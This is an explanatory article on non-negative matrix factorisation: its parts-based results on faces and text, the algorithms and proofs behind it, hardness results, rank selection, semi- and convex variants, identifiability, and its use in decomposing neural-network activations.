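# Part-based representations: non-negative matrix factorisation and additive decompositions in deep neural networks

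## Building a whole by adding parts

A part-based representation describes an object as a sum of components, each present in some amount. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) learns such components from examples. Given a table of non-negative numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or word counts, an NMF algorithm finds a small set of non-negative vectors that can be added together, with non-negative weights, to approximate each row. Analysts use it to find facial features in photographs, topics in collections of text and sources of air pollution. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also applied it to deep neural networks. The table then holds numbers that a network computes between input and output, and researchers use the components to describe what the network has detected.

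The idea reached a wide audience in 1999, when Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung published *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* in Nature. Psychologists and physiologists had evidence that the brain represents objects by their parts, but little was known about how a brain or a computer might learn those parts. Lee and Seung proposed that allowing only addition, not subtraction, would do much to make this learning possible. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization through Cone Collapse* (2025) still introduces NMF as the additive, parts-based alternative to older methods of compressing data.

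### One equation, three constraints

Put the data in a matrix A with one example per row, so that n examples with p measurements each give n rows and p columns. A factorisation approximates A by the product of two smaller matrices, A ≈ UW, where U has n rows and r columns and W has r rows and p columns. The analyst chooses r, the rank, in advance, and normally makes it much smaller than n or p. For a single example i the equation reads

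aᵢ ≈ Uᵢ₁w₁ + Uᵢ₂w₂ + … + Uᵢᵣwᵣ

Here wₖ, the k-th row of W, is a part, and the coefficient Uᵢₖ is the amount of that part in example i. A part has as many entries as an example, so a part of a set of images can itself be viewed as an image. The residual, A − UW, is the difference between A and its reconstruction UW.

Lee and Seung pointed out that two well-known methods and NMF all fit this equation but put different constraints on U and W. A rank-two factorisation of three four-pixel images illustrates the difference. The images are (1, 1, 0, 0), with the left pair lit; (0, 0, 1, 1), with the right pair lit; and (1, 1, 1, 1), with every pixel lit.

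Vector quantisation, usually done with k-means clustering, requires each row of U to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each example is then described by just one row of W, and the rows of W become prototypes, each an average of the examples assigned to it. Two prototypes cannot reproduce three different images, so the best compromise keeps one of the half-lit images intact and averages the other with the fully lit one. This gives a prototype such as (1, 1, ½, ½), which matches neither of the images it averages.

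Principal component analysis (PCA) lets every example draw on every row of W. It requires the rows of W to be perpendicular and have length one, and the columns of U to be perpendicular, but it puts no limit on signs. For the toy images it yields (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½). (Textbook PCA first subtracts the average example from each row, but Lee and Seung left out this step, as does the toy case.) The sum of the two components gives the left pair, their difference gives the right pair, and twice the first component, an even grey, gives the full image. The reconstruction is perfect, but it describes the right pair as "grey everywhere, minus some left, plus some right", and an observer would not call either component a piece of the picture.

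NMF requires only that no entry of U or W be negative. It finds the parts (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and the fully lit image is the sum of the two. Several parts can contribute to one example, as in PCA, but one part cannot subtract what another adds.

### Faces and encyclopedia articles

Lee and Seung ran all three methods on 2,429 frontal photographs of faces, aligned by hand on a 19 × 19 pixel grid, so A had 2,429 rows and 361 columns. At rank 49, U and W together hold about 137,000 numbers, compared with 877,000 in A. NMF started from random non-negative values and improved them round by round with an update rule. The result had mostly settled in under 50 rounds, but the published images used 500, which took a few hours on a Pentium II computer.

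Vector quantisation produced 49 prototypical whole faces. PCA produced "eigenfaces", some of which resembled distorted whole faces. Many had no obvious visual meaning, because large positive and negative contributions must cancel to produce a face. NMF produced small patches showing several versions of mouths, noses and other features, in different places or shapes. Each patch contributed to at least one face, but no face used them all. Hoyer reran the experiment on the same photographs in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* and obtained the same kind of parts.

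Two further comparisons suggest that the parts came mainly from the ban on subtraction. Lee and Seung had scored the fit with a measure suited to count data, but the parts looked similar when they switched to squared error. They also considered independent component analysis (ICA), a relative of PCA that makes the coefficients statistically independent. It gave whole-face images again. They explain that the parts of a face tend to occur together, so a method that assumes independence is badly suited to finding them. Another version of ICA, which makes the images independent instead of the coefficients, does give local images, but every face then needs all of them, in combinations where some cancel others.

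Local parts are also useful when a face is partly covered. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, gives the example of a new face wearing sunglasses. The NMF parts for the lips or the moustache still fit the uncovered region, whereas each PCA component spreads over the whole face, so covering the eyes disturbs all of them.

For text, Lee and Seung counted words in 30,991 articles of the Grolier encyclopedia. Their vocabulary was the 15,276 most frequent words after they removed the 430 most common, such as "the" and "and". Each row of A was an article, and each entry was the number of times a word appeared in it, regardless of word order. With the rank set to 200, each row of W is a list of word frequencies whose highest entries read like a topic. One topic had "court", "supreme", "constitutional" and "justice" near the top, and another had "president", "senate",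 "congress" and "elected". The article on the Constitution of the United States, which contains "president" 148 times and "congress" 124 times, became a sum with high weights on these two topics and none on topics about flowers or diseases.

A plain list of prototypes would badly handle a word with two meanings, such as "lead". This word had a high frequency in two of the 200 topics, once beside "metal", "copper" and "steel" and once beside "person", "rules" and "law". The equation allows a word to appear in more than one row of W, so the metal and the verb could go to different parts, and the other words in an article determine which part the article receives. Vector quantisation would permit only one topic per article. PCA would assign every topic to every article, many of them in negative amounts, which are hard to interpret.

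The evidence in both experiments is mainly visual. Lee and Seung printed all 49 face parts but only six of the 200 topics, and they did not report how many of the other 194 a reader could name.

### Why forbidding subtraction favours small parts

Sparsity (parts that are mostly zeros) and locality (parts confined to one region of an image) both come from NMF's non-negativity constraint, through more than one mechanism. The definition of NMF does not explicitly require either property.

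If an example uses a part that lights a pixel, no other part can remove that brightness. When the reconstruction is exact, every part that an example uses must therefore be zero wherever the example is zero. For this reason, the toy images have only one solution, apart from order and scale. The image (1, 1, 0, 0) can use only parts that are dark on the right, (0, 0, 1, 1) can use only parts that are dark on the left, and a rank of two allows one of each. Ordinary NMF only approximates its data, so a part may be slightly positive where the example is zero, which adds some error. Gillis and Glineur (2009), in *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, enforced these zeros by requiring that UW never exceed A at any entry, and their parts became sparser still.

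The preparation of the face images probably helped here. Lee and Seung rescaled each photograph to a mean brightness of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25, then clipped the values to between 0 and 1. Any pixel more than one standard deviation darker than its photograph's average thus became exactly zero, which gave the data many dark regions that the parts had to leave dark.

Having only a few parts also favours facial features over whole faces. Gillis argues that a few dozen parts have to rebuild thousands of images, so each part must recur in many of them. One shape of mouth can be reused for hundreds of people, but a complete face recurs only in faces that closely resemble it. The same argument applies to text, with sets of words in place of regions of the image. Topics can only be combined by adding their vocabularies together, so a useful topic is a group of words that many articles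 share.

The mathematical reason for exact zeros lies in the conditions that any solution has to meet. Let F = ½‖A − UW‖² be half the sum of the squared residuals, and let ∇F be the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the entries of W. At a solution,

W ≥ 0, ∇F ≥ 0, and Wₖⱼ · (∇F)ₖⱼ = 0 for every k and j

The last condition means that each entry of W is either zero or at a point where a small change brings no improvement. If the error would keep falling as an entry went below zero, the constraint holds that entry at exactly zero. The same is true for U. PCA has no such constraint, so its entries can be negative, which lets it fit the data better. No factorisation of the same rank has a lower squared error than PCA, and Gillis and Glineur count NMF's larger error among its drawbacks.

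These arguments show only that NMF tends to learn parts. Hoyer calls the sparseness of NMF a side-effect that the user cannot control, and found that NMF learned whole faces when the face images were less carefully aligned. Donoho and Stodden gave conditions under which NMF provably recovers the correct parts. Other work builds sparseness into the method. *Non-negative sparse coding* adds it to the objective, and *Randomized block proximal method with locally Lipschitz continuous gradient* (2025) repeats the "parts of objects" demonstration on images of a figure with movable limbs, with a fixed limit on the number of non-zero pixels in each part.

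### What the model leaves out

Lee and Seung did not expect NMF to find parts in images of objects seen from very different viewpoints, or of objects with many joints. A part in NMF is a fixed pattern of pixels, so if a mouth moves a few pixels to the left, the factorisation needs another part to represent it. This is why even the aligned faces required several mouth parts. Lee and Seung thought a model for harder cases would need several levels of hidden variables, with parts made of smaller parts. Non-negativity might help such a model, but they did not claim it would be sufficient.

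They also noted that NMF learns nothing about the "syntactic" relationships between parts. The sum UW is defined for any non-negative coefficients, so the model allows a face with two noses or none.

Relationships of this kind were central to a theory they cited as background. *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) proposed that people recognise objects from a stock of about 36 simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders and wedges, called geons. Two or three geons in the right arrangement are enough for quick recognition, even when much of the object is hidden. The arrangement is essential, since moving a cup's curved handle from the side of the cylinder to across the top makes it a pail. An additive model could represent both objects only by storing the handle twice, once for each position.

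The physiological evidence that the brain represents objects by their parts was also mixed. Wachsmuth, Oram and Perrett (1994), in *Recognition of Objects and Their Component Parts*, recorded from single cells in the temporal cortex of macaque monkeys. They took 53 cells that responded to the sight of a whole human body and tested them with the head alone and the body without the head. Of these, 22 responded to only one of the two (17 to the head, 5 to the rest of the body) and 22 responded to either. The remaining 9 responded only to the whole body, which would not be expected of cells that add up contributions from separate parts. Of the 39 cells tested with different views, 35 responded differently depending on the view, such as front or back. Wachsmuth and colleagues took this as evidence against Biederman's geons, which the brain should represent in the same way from most angles. The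 finding is less of a problem for NMF, whose parts are tied to one view.

The mathematics had a forerunner too, from outside the study of vision. Paatero and Tapper (1994), in *Positive matrix factorization*, developed the same decomposition for environmental measurements. Their data were typically tables of samples by chemical species, and the usual tool was PCA followed by a rotation of the components. EPA (2021), the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives one of the objections to that tool, which is that it fits the data well without producing a unique solution. Paatero and Tapper had another: often no rotation could remove all the negative entries, and a pollution source cannot emit a negative amount of sulphur. They therefore required U and W to be non-negative. They also divided each residual by σᵢⱼ, the known uncertainty of that measurement, and minimised

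Σᵢⱼ ((A − UW)ᵢⱼ / σᵢⱼ)²

so that unreliable readings counted for less.

Here the parts physically add. Gillis gives a similar case from images taken at 100 to 200 wavelengths. If a pixel covers 30% grass and 70% road, the light from it is, to a good approximation, 0.3 times the spectrum of grass plus 0.7 times the spectrum of road. In an image of a face, light from the nose does not add to light from the cheek behind it, and the case for non-negativity rests instead on the intuition that wholes consist of parts put together. Anyone who applies NMF to a new kind of data has to ask which of these situations it resembles.

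### Activations as pixels

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a vector x, multiplies it by a matrix Z of learned weights, usually adds a constant to each entry, and then applies a fixed function g to every entry separately. Each entry of the result is the activation of one unit in the layer, and the vector of activations becomes the input to the next layer. *Deep matrix factorizations* (2020) leaves out the constants and writes a layer as g(Zx). It compares this with matrix factorisation, where a product of matrices also links one description of the data to another.

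A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(x, 0). It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so (2.1, −0.7, 0.4) becomes (2.1, 0, 0.4). A classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, ends with a layer that has no ReLU and outputs one score, called a logit, for each class. To turn the logits into probabilities, the classifier raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. For example, logits of 2, 0 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

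NMF formally requires only that its data be non-negative, and a layer's activations always are after a ReLU. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) makes this point about image classifiers and shows how to build the matrix. A layer in such a network typically outputs c activations at each position of an h × w grid, so n images give a matrix A with n·h·w rows, one per position, and c columns, one per type of unit. *CRAFT* (2022) instead averages over the grid, which leaves one row per image fragment. In both cases, a row of W represents a group of units that tend to be active together, much as a part of a face was a group of pixels that tend to be bright together.

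*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) lists k-means, PCA and NMF as different constraints on the same factorisation of a network's activations, along with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a few active features. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) explains that PCA first subtracts the mean activation, so its components describe departures from the average in both directions. NMF does not shift the activations, so a zero still means that a unit did not respond.

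It is less clear how far the resemblance to pixels goes. Lee and Seung suggested a biological reason for additive parts: a neuron's firing rate is never negative, and a synapse does not change from excitatory to inhibitory. A ReLU network shares only the first of these properties. Its weights can have either sign and can change sign during training, so a later layer can subtract the activations of an earlier one, and an active unit can lower a class's score as well as raise it. NMF can therefore describe a layer's activations as sums of parts even when the network's later computations involve a lot of subtraction. Where a layer has no ReLU, as with the logits, plain NMF cannot represent any negative entries, because a sum of non-negative parts cannot be negative.

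## How a non-negative factorisation is computed

An algorithm for NMF needs a number that measures how badly UW fits A, and a way to lower it without letting any entry go negative. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, a conference paper of 2000, gave simple update rules for two such measures. One is the squared error,

‖A − UW‖² = Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − (UW)ᵢⱼ)²

and the other is a generalised form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which statisticians use to compare probability distributions:

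D(A‖UW) = Σᵢⱼ ( Aᵢⱼ log(Aᵢⱼ / (UW)ᵢⱼ) − Aᵢⱼ + (UW)ᵢⱼ )

The squared error and the KL divergence are both zero for a perfect reconstruction and positive otherwise. The squared error depends only on the difference between the data and the reconstruction, while the KL divergence also depends on how large the values are. If the data contain 12 and the reconstruction gives 10, the KL divergence is 0.188. For 1,002 and 1,000 it is only 0.002, although the squared error is 4 in both cases. The KL divergence therefore suits word counts, where a difference of two matters for a rare word but hardly at all for a common one.

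### Multiplicative updates

Suppose the parts W are fixed, and take a single example a with coefficients u. Half its squared error is F(u) = ½‖a − uW‖², and the derivative of F with respect to the coefficient uₖ is (uWWᵀ)ₖ − (aWᵀ)ₖ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The term (aWᵀ)ₖ is the overlap between the example and part k: multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The term (uWWᵀ)ₖ is the overlap between the current reconstruction and the same part. Gradient descent changes each coefficient in the direction that lowers the error, with a step size ηₖ:

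uₖ ← uₖ + ηₖ [(aWᵀ)ₖ − (uWWᵀ)ₖ]

With a constant step size, the subtraction can push a coefficient below zero. Lee and Seung instead chose ηₖ = uₖ / (uWWᵀ)ₖ. The subtracted term then equals uₖ and cancels the uₖ at the start, which leaves

uₖ ← uₖ · (aWᵀ)ₖ / (uWWᵀ)ₖ

Every quantity on the right is non-negative, so the new coefficient is too. It grows if the example overlaps the part more than the reconstruction does, and shrinks if the opposite is true. The same argument works for W with U fixed, and the full algorithm alternates between the two rules:

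Uᵢₖ ← Uᵢₖ · (AWᵀ)ᵢₖ / (UWWᵀ)ᵢₖ

Wₖⱼ ← Wₖⱼ · (UᵀA)ₖⱼ / (UᵀUW)ₖⱼ

To illustrate one update, let the parts be (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the example (2, 5, 3) and the starting coefficients (1, 1). The reconstruction is (1, 2, 1), so the residual is (1, 3, 2) and the squared error is 1 + 9 + 4 = 14. The example's dot products with the two parts are 2 + 5 = 7 and 5 + 3 = 8, and the reconstruction's are both 3, so the update multiplies the coefficients by 7/3 and 8/3. The new reconstruction is (7/3, 5, 8/3), with a squared error of 2/9. The exact coefficients are (2, 3), since 2·(1, 1, 0) + 3·(0, 1, 1) = (2, 5, 3). A second update gives about (2.23, 2.78), with a squared error of about 0.099, and later updates approach (2, 3) in ever smaller steps.

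For the KL divergence, a different choice of step size gives

Uᵢₖ ← Uᵢₖ · [Σⱼ Wₖⱼ Aᵢⱼ / (UW)ᵢⱼ] / Σⱼ Wₖⱼ

and a matching rule for W. Each entry of the example is now divided by its reconstruction before the overlap is taken. In the same small case the new coefficients are 9/4 and 11/4. The reconstruction (2.25, 5, 2.75) already has the right total, 10, as it does after every KL update of the coefficients.

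### Why the error never rises

These steps are not small, and a gradient step that is too long can overshoot and raise the error. Lee and Seung ruled this out with an auxiliary function, a simpler function G that lies on or above F everywhere and touches it at the current coefficients u′. If u* is the lowest point of G, then

F(u*) ≤ G(u*, u′) ≤ G(u′, u′) = F(u′)

so a move from u′ to u* cannot raise F.

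To build G, they used the fact that F is quadratic, with the matrix WWᵀ describing its curvature. They replaced WWᵀ by a diagonal matrix K whose k-th entry is (u′WWᵀ)ₖ / u′ₖ. Because K is diagonal, each coefficient has its own separate minimum, and solving for it gives exactly the multiplicative update. What remains is to show that G never falls below F. For a change of coefficients d, write dₖ = u′ₖzₖ. The gap between G and F is then half of

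dKdᵀ − dWWᵀdᵀ = ½ Σₖₗ (WWᵀ)ₖₗ u′ₖ u′ₗ (zₖ − zₗ)²

No term in this sum can be negative, because W and u′ have no negative entries. In the worked case, both diagonal entries of K are 3, and the minimum of G guarantees a squared error of at most 1/3 after one update. The actual error is 2/9. The proof for the KL divergence follows the same pattern, using a G derived from the convexity of the negative logarithm.

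### Two easy halves of a hard problem

With W fixed, finding the best non-negative coefficients for an example is a non-negative least squares problem. This problem is convex: the error at any point between two candidate solutions is never above the straight line joining their errors. Any local minimum is therefore also a global one. Each example's coefficients can be found independently, so solving for U splits into n small problems. Solving for W with U fixed splits in the same way into p problems, one for each column of the data.

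Such a problem can't be solved by running ordinary least squares and then replacing negative coefficients with zero. For the example (0, 1, 3) and the same two parts, ordinary least squares gives (−2/3, 7/3). Replacing −2/3 with zero gives (0, 7/3), which has a squared error of 20/9, but (0, 2) has a squared error of 2, because the best second coefficient changes when the first is set to zero.

The classic exact method is an active-set algorithm that Charles Lawson and Richard Hanson published in 1974. It starts with all coefficients at zero. At each step, it adds the part that would reduce the error fastest, solves ordinary least squares over the parts added so far, and removes any part whose coefficient would turn negative. For (2, 5, 3), it first adds (0, 1, 1), with coefficient 4. The residual (2, 1, −1) has an inner product of 3 with (1, 1, 0), so the algorithm adds that part and solves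 for both, which gives coefficients of 2 for (1, 1, 0) and 3 for (0, 1, 1).

An NMF model also uses non-negative least squares to encode a new example after training. The parts stay fixed, and the solver finds only the coefficients. A single matrix multiplication is enough for PCA but not for NMF, because the set of parts with zero coefficients varies from example to example. Methods that trace a coefficient back to the network's input therefore have to differentiate through the solver.

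The problem is no longer convex when U and W vary together, even if both are single numbers. To factorise the number 1 as u·w, one can take u = 2 and w = ½, or u = ½ and w = 2. Both factorisations are exact, but halfway between them u and w are both 1.25, and their product is 1.5625. An algorithm that only reduces the error from one starting point may therefore miss a better factorisation elsewhere.

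A better search method is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, proved that an exact version of the problem is NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether a non-negative matrix of ordinary rank r can be reproduced exactly by non-negative U and W with r parts. A method that always decided this in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size) would also give polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

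Vavasis's proof restates the question as whether, given a set of points inside a polyhedron, some simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three) contains all the points and stays within the polyhedron. The building block is a unit square with four points at (0, ½), (1, ½), (½, ¼) and (½, ¾). Exactly two triangles contain all four points and stay within the square, one pointing left and one pointing right. He used them to represent "true" and "false", and combined many such squares to encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about whether a set of logical conditions has a solution. Approximate NMF is also NP-hard, since a method that always found the smallest possible error would reveal whether that error is zero.

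A small fixed rank makes the exact problem solvable in polynomial time, but not the approximate one. *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) proves that finding the lowest squared error is NP-hard even with only two parts. The proof builds a matrix from a network of points and links. One part accounts for most of the matrix, and the remainder is positive for linked pairs of points and negative for unlinked ones. The best second part then gives the size of the largest group in which every point is linked to every other, which is also NP-hard to find. With a single part the problem is easy, because the best unconstrained approximation of a non-negative matrix is already non-negative.

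These results concern the worst case. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) reports very similar factors from several random starts of NMF. NP-hardness means only that an analyst cannot count on such similarity for a new matrix.

### Faster ways to solve each half

Multiplicative updates became the most popular NMF algorithm, but *Accelerated Multiplicative Updates and Hierarchical ALS Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* reports that they converge slowly, especially on data with few zeros. That 2011 paper and others recommend algorithms that still alternate between U and W but compute each one differently.

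Alternating non-negative least squares solves exactly for W or U while holding the other fixed, then switches. *A Multilevel Approach For Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2010) notes that these exact solutions require a relatively large amount of computation. The solver has to find which coefficients are zero, and with many parts there are many possible combinations. Block principal pivoting, which *PL-NMF* (2019) lists among the standard choices, speeds up the search by moving groups of coefficients into or out of the zero set at once.

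Coordinate descent avoids the search by changing one coefficient at a time. With everything else fixed, the error is a parabola in that coefficient, so the best value is either the bottom of the parabola or, if that is negative, zero:

uₖ ← max(0, uₖ + [(aWᵀ)ₖ − (uWWᵀ)ₖ] / (WWᵀ)ₖₖ)

The NMF version, hierarchical alternating least squares (HALS), applies this formula to U one whole column at a time and treats the rows of W the same way. *An Efficient Newton Algorithm for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2026) points out that the large products, such as AWᵀ, need computing only once per half, so several passes over the columns take little more computation than one.

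In the worked case, the first pass of coordinate descent gives (3, 2.5), with a squared error of 1.5, compared with 2/9 for the multiplicative update. After the second pass the errors are nearly equal, at 0.094 and 0.099 respectively, and after the third they are 0.006 and 0.044. *Fast Convolutive Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Coordinate and Block Coordinate Updates* (2019) suggests that HALS has the advantage in larger experiments because, for a similar amount of arithmetic, it solves many small problems exactly, whereas a multiplicative update takes one inexact gradient step.

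The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) separates the fitting from the constraint. It keeps two copies of the coefficients: u, which may be negative, and v, which may not. A third vector d accumulates their disagreement, and a positive constant ρ sets how strongly the copies pull together. Each round has three steps:

u ← (aWᵀ + ρ(v − d)) (WWᵀ + ρI)⁻¹

v ← max(0, u + d)

d ← d + u − v

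Here I is the identity matrix. The matrix inverse is the same for every example, so the program computes it only once. The constraint appears only in the second step, so replacing that line is enough to impose a different constraint. The drawbacks are that ρ needs tuning and that u can contain negative entries until the two copies agree.

Because the joint problem is non-convex, none of these methods is guaranteed to find a global optimum. According to Gillis, HALS reaches a stationary point under mild assumptions. A stationary point is a factorisation that satisfies the optimality conditions for W given earlier and their counterparts for U. It is uncertain whether multiplicative updates always reach such a point. Lee and Seung concluded from their proof that the updates find at least a local optimum, but an error that never rises can still level off at a point that is not a local optimum.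 An entry that reaches zero also stays at zero, because the updates can only multiply it, even if a positive value would reduce the error.

### Starting values

Random starting values, as in the face experiment, need no preparation, but different values can lead to different parts. Analysts therefore commonly run the algorithm several times and keep the factorisation with the lowest error. Ding and colleagues instead started from the U of a k-means clustering and added 0.2 to every entry so that multiplicative updates could change the entries that had been zero.

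Non-negative double singular value decomposition (NNDSVD), a method by Boutsidis and Gallopoulos, gives a repeatable starting point. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes A as a sum of layers in order of importance, each a column of amounts multiplied by a row pattern. The first r layers give the best unconstrained approximation of rank r, the same one as PCA without subtracting the mean. The first layer of a non-negative matrix can always be taken as non-negative, so NNDSVD uses it unchanged. In later layers, both the amounts and the pattern have mixed signs, so NNDSVD splits each into its positive entries and the absolute values of its negative ones. It then pairs the two positive pieces with each other, does the same with the two negative pieces, and keeps the pair with the larger product of lengths as the starting coefficients and part.

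In the earlier toy case, with images lit on the left, on the right and everywhere, the second SVD pattern is (½, ½, −½, −½), in amounts proportional to 1, −1 and 0. The positive pair is a left-hand part with coefficients (1, 0, 0), and the equally large negative pair is a right-hand part with coefficients (0, 1, 0). Whichever pair NNDSVD keeps, the fully lit image starts with a zero coefficient for that part. Multiplicative updates cannot change a zero, so they cannot reach the perfect solution, in which the fully lit image uses both parts, but coordinate descent can. A common variant of NNDSVD for multiplicative updates fills the zeros with small positive numbers or with the average of A.

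### Choosing the rank

Raising the rank never increases the lowest achievable error, because an extra part can always be left unused, so analysts cannot choose a rank by error alone. They often plot the error against the rank and look for a bend after which further parts bring little improvement, or they use a score such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each extra number in U and W. Prior knowledge, such as how many pollution sources are plausible, can also help.

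Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, proposed a rule from the philosophy of causality. Under the common cause principle, a correlation between two variables is explained by a third, their common cause, and the two are independent once the third is known. An exact NMF has this form if one reads the data as a table of probabilities, with the pixel and the image as the two variables and the part as their common cause.

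The rule estimates the rank as the smallest number of parts for which every pixel's share of each image lies between its smallest and largest shares of the parts. A pixel's share is its brightness divided by the total brightness of the image or part. In an exact factorisation, each image, once divided by its total brightness, is a weighted average of the parts divided by theirs, so every pixel's share must lie within this range. With too few parts, some pixels' shares fall outside it.

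The estimate was 26 for Olivetti, a set of 400 photographs of 40 people, and 30 for UTKFace, a larger and more varied set of faces. It was 14 for Swimmer, a set of 256 artificial images of a figure whose four limbs each take four positions. The correct number for Swimmer is 17, one part for the body and 16 for the limb positions, so the estimate was three too low. BIC gave 17 for Swimmer, but it had no minimum after the experimenters inverted each pixel with a probability of 5%, and it had none for UTKFace even without noise.

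Some of Khalafyan and colleagues' results do not support their description of the estimate as stable under weak noise. With 5% of the pixels inverted, the estimate for Swimmer rose from 14 to 44 when they let 1% of the comparisons fail, and to 76 when they let only 0.1% fail. With 25% inverted, it fell to 22 and 30, respectively. The rule gives an answer where BIC gives none, but that answer depends heavily on the share of comparisons allowed to fail.

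They also tested whether the parts are reproducible, which matters more for interpreting them. They factorised UTKFace at rank 36, near the estimated rank, from two random starts. They then matched the parts in pairs and measured the cosine distance between them, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for non-negative vectors with no overlap. The median was 0.017, but one pair reached 0.99, so at least one part from the first run had no close counterpart in the second. In another test, they factorised two separate halves of the photographs, one with a quarter of its pixels inverted. The mean distance was 0.11 at rank 36 and 0.46 at rank 108, so the parts were less sensitive to noise near the estimated rank.

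### Semi-NMF and convex NMF

When data have negative entries, as in a layer without a ReLU, adding a constant to make every entry non-negative works poorly. Ding and colleagues tried this on a dataset called Wave, grouping examples by their coefficients and comparing the groups with two known classes. Adding the constant lowered accuracy from 0.590 to 0.503, about what random guessing would achieve.

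The 0.590 came from their own alternative, semi-NMF. It uses the same equation, A ≈ UW, but requires only U to be non-negative, while A and W may have either sign. They motivate it as a relaxation of k-means, whose prototypes already have mixed signs. Semi-NMF lets each example use several prototypes, in any non-negative amounts, instead of just one.

With no constraint on W, the best parts for a given U come from ordinary least squares:

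W ← (UᵀU)⁻¹UᵀA

The old multiplicative rule for U no longer works, because overlaps can now be negative and would flip the sign of a coefficient. For any matrix M, let M⁺ contain its positive entries and M⁻ the absolute values of its negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, so that M = M⁺ − M⁻. The rule becomes

Uᵢₖ ← Uᵢₖ · √( [(AWᵀ)⁺ + U(WWᵀ)⁻]ᵢₖ / [(AWᵀ)⁻ + U(WWᵀ)⁺]ᵢₖ )

The terms that increase the coefficient are in the numerator, and those that decrease it are in the denominator. The square root comes from another auxiliary function, which also shows that the error never rises. The rule has the same weaknesses as its predecessor, and *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) replaces it with coordinate descent for U.

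Signed parts fit better, but they no longer have to be zero wherever an example that uses them is zero. That constraint was the main source of sparsity in NMF and made its parts look like pieces. In the toy case, semi-NMF can use the parts (2, 2, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 2, 2). Two thirds of the first plus one third of the second gives exactly (1, 1, 0, 0), and one of each gives the fully lit image. The coefficients are non-negative and the reconstruction is perfect, but each part subtracts from pixels that the other adds to.

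Gillis and Kumar showed that the remaining constraint restricts the fit very little, because the best semi-NMF with r parts is always at least as accurate as the best unconstrained approximation of rank r − 1. For example, any set of points in a plane fits inside a large enough triangle, whose three corners can serve as parts. For non-negative data, the constraint usually doesn't reduce accuracy. If every two examples are connected by a chain in which each example shares a non-zero entry with the next, semi-NMF can match the SVD at the same rank, and a simple transformation of the SVD gives the solution. Gillis and Kumar therefore doubt that semi-NMF makes sense for non-negative data unless it has an extra requirement, such as sparse coefficients.

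For mixed-sign data, the non-negativity constraint restricts the fit, and finding the best semi-NMF is NP-hard even with one part. Sometimes no best solution exists, as when the examples (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) are fitted with two parts. If the parts are (1, δ) and (−1, δ) for a small positive δ, they almost equal the first two examples, and the third is exactly 1/(2δ) times the sum of the parts. As δ shrinks, the error approaches zero without reaching it, and the coefficients of the third example grow without limit.

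Convex NMF, also from Ding and colleagues, still allows mixed-sign data but requires each part to be a weighted average of examples (rows of A). Thus W = CA and the model is A ≈ UCA, where U and C are non-negative and each row of C sums to one. Each part then resembles a typical member of a group of examples. On a small mixed-sign matrix with two clear clusters, the distance between the parts and the k-means prototypes was 0.08 for convex NMF and 0.53 for semi-NMF. Convex NMF fit the data somewhat worse, with a residual of 0.309, compared with 0.279 for both semi-NMF and the SVD.

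The algorithm alternates between multiplicative updates for U and C that have the same square-root form. The updates require only the matrix AAᵀ, which contains the inner products between all pairs of examples, so they also work when only similarities between examples are available. Across seven datasets, 49% to 64% of the coefficients in U were non-zero, compared with 82% to nearly 100% for semi-NMF. Semi-NMF recovered the known classes more accurately on all seven, though often by a small margin.

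## When the parts found are the true ones

An exact factorisation of A need not be the only one. Take any invertible r × r matrix Q and insert it, followed by its inverse, between the two factors:

UW = (UQ)(Q⁻¹W)

*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that if coefficients U and parts W fit the data, then UQ and Q⁻¹W fit equally well for any invertible matrix Q. Non-negativity rules out every Q that puts a negative number into either factor. If the only matrices left are those that reorder the parts or change their scale, the factorisation is identifiable. When the data were in fact made by adding parts, an exact fit must consist of those parts if the factorisation is identifiable, but could consist of the wrong ones if it is not.

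### Cones around the data

With two pixels, an image is a point in the plane and a part is a ray from the origin. The non-negative combinations of two parts fill the wedge between their rays, and with more pixels and parts the wedge becomes a cone. In an exact NMF, the cone must contain every data point, so that no coefficient is negative, and lie inside the non-negative region, so that no part has a negative entry.

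The two-pixel images (1, 2) and (2, 1) can be built exactly from many different pairs of non-negative parts. The parts can be the coordinate axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the pixel values as coefficients, or the two images themselves. Many pairs in between also work, such as (3, 1) and (1, 3), since (1, 2) is ⅛ of the first plus ⅝ of the second. The data do not favour any of these pairs. If the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) are added to the data, only the axes still work, because the wedge of images that the parts can produce must reach both axes, and non-negative parts cannot extend it beyond them.

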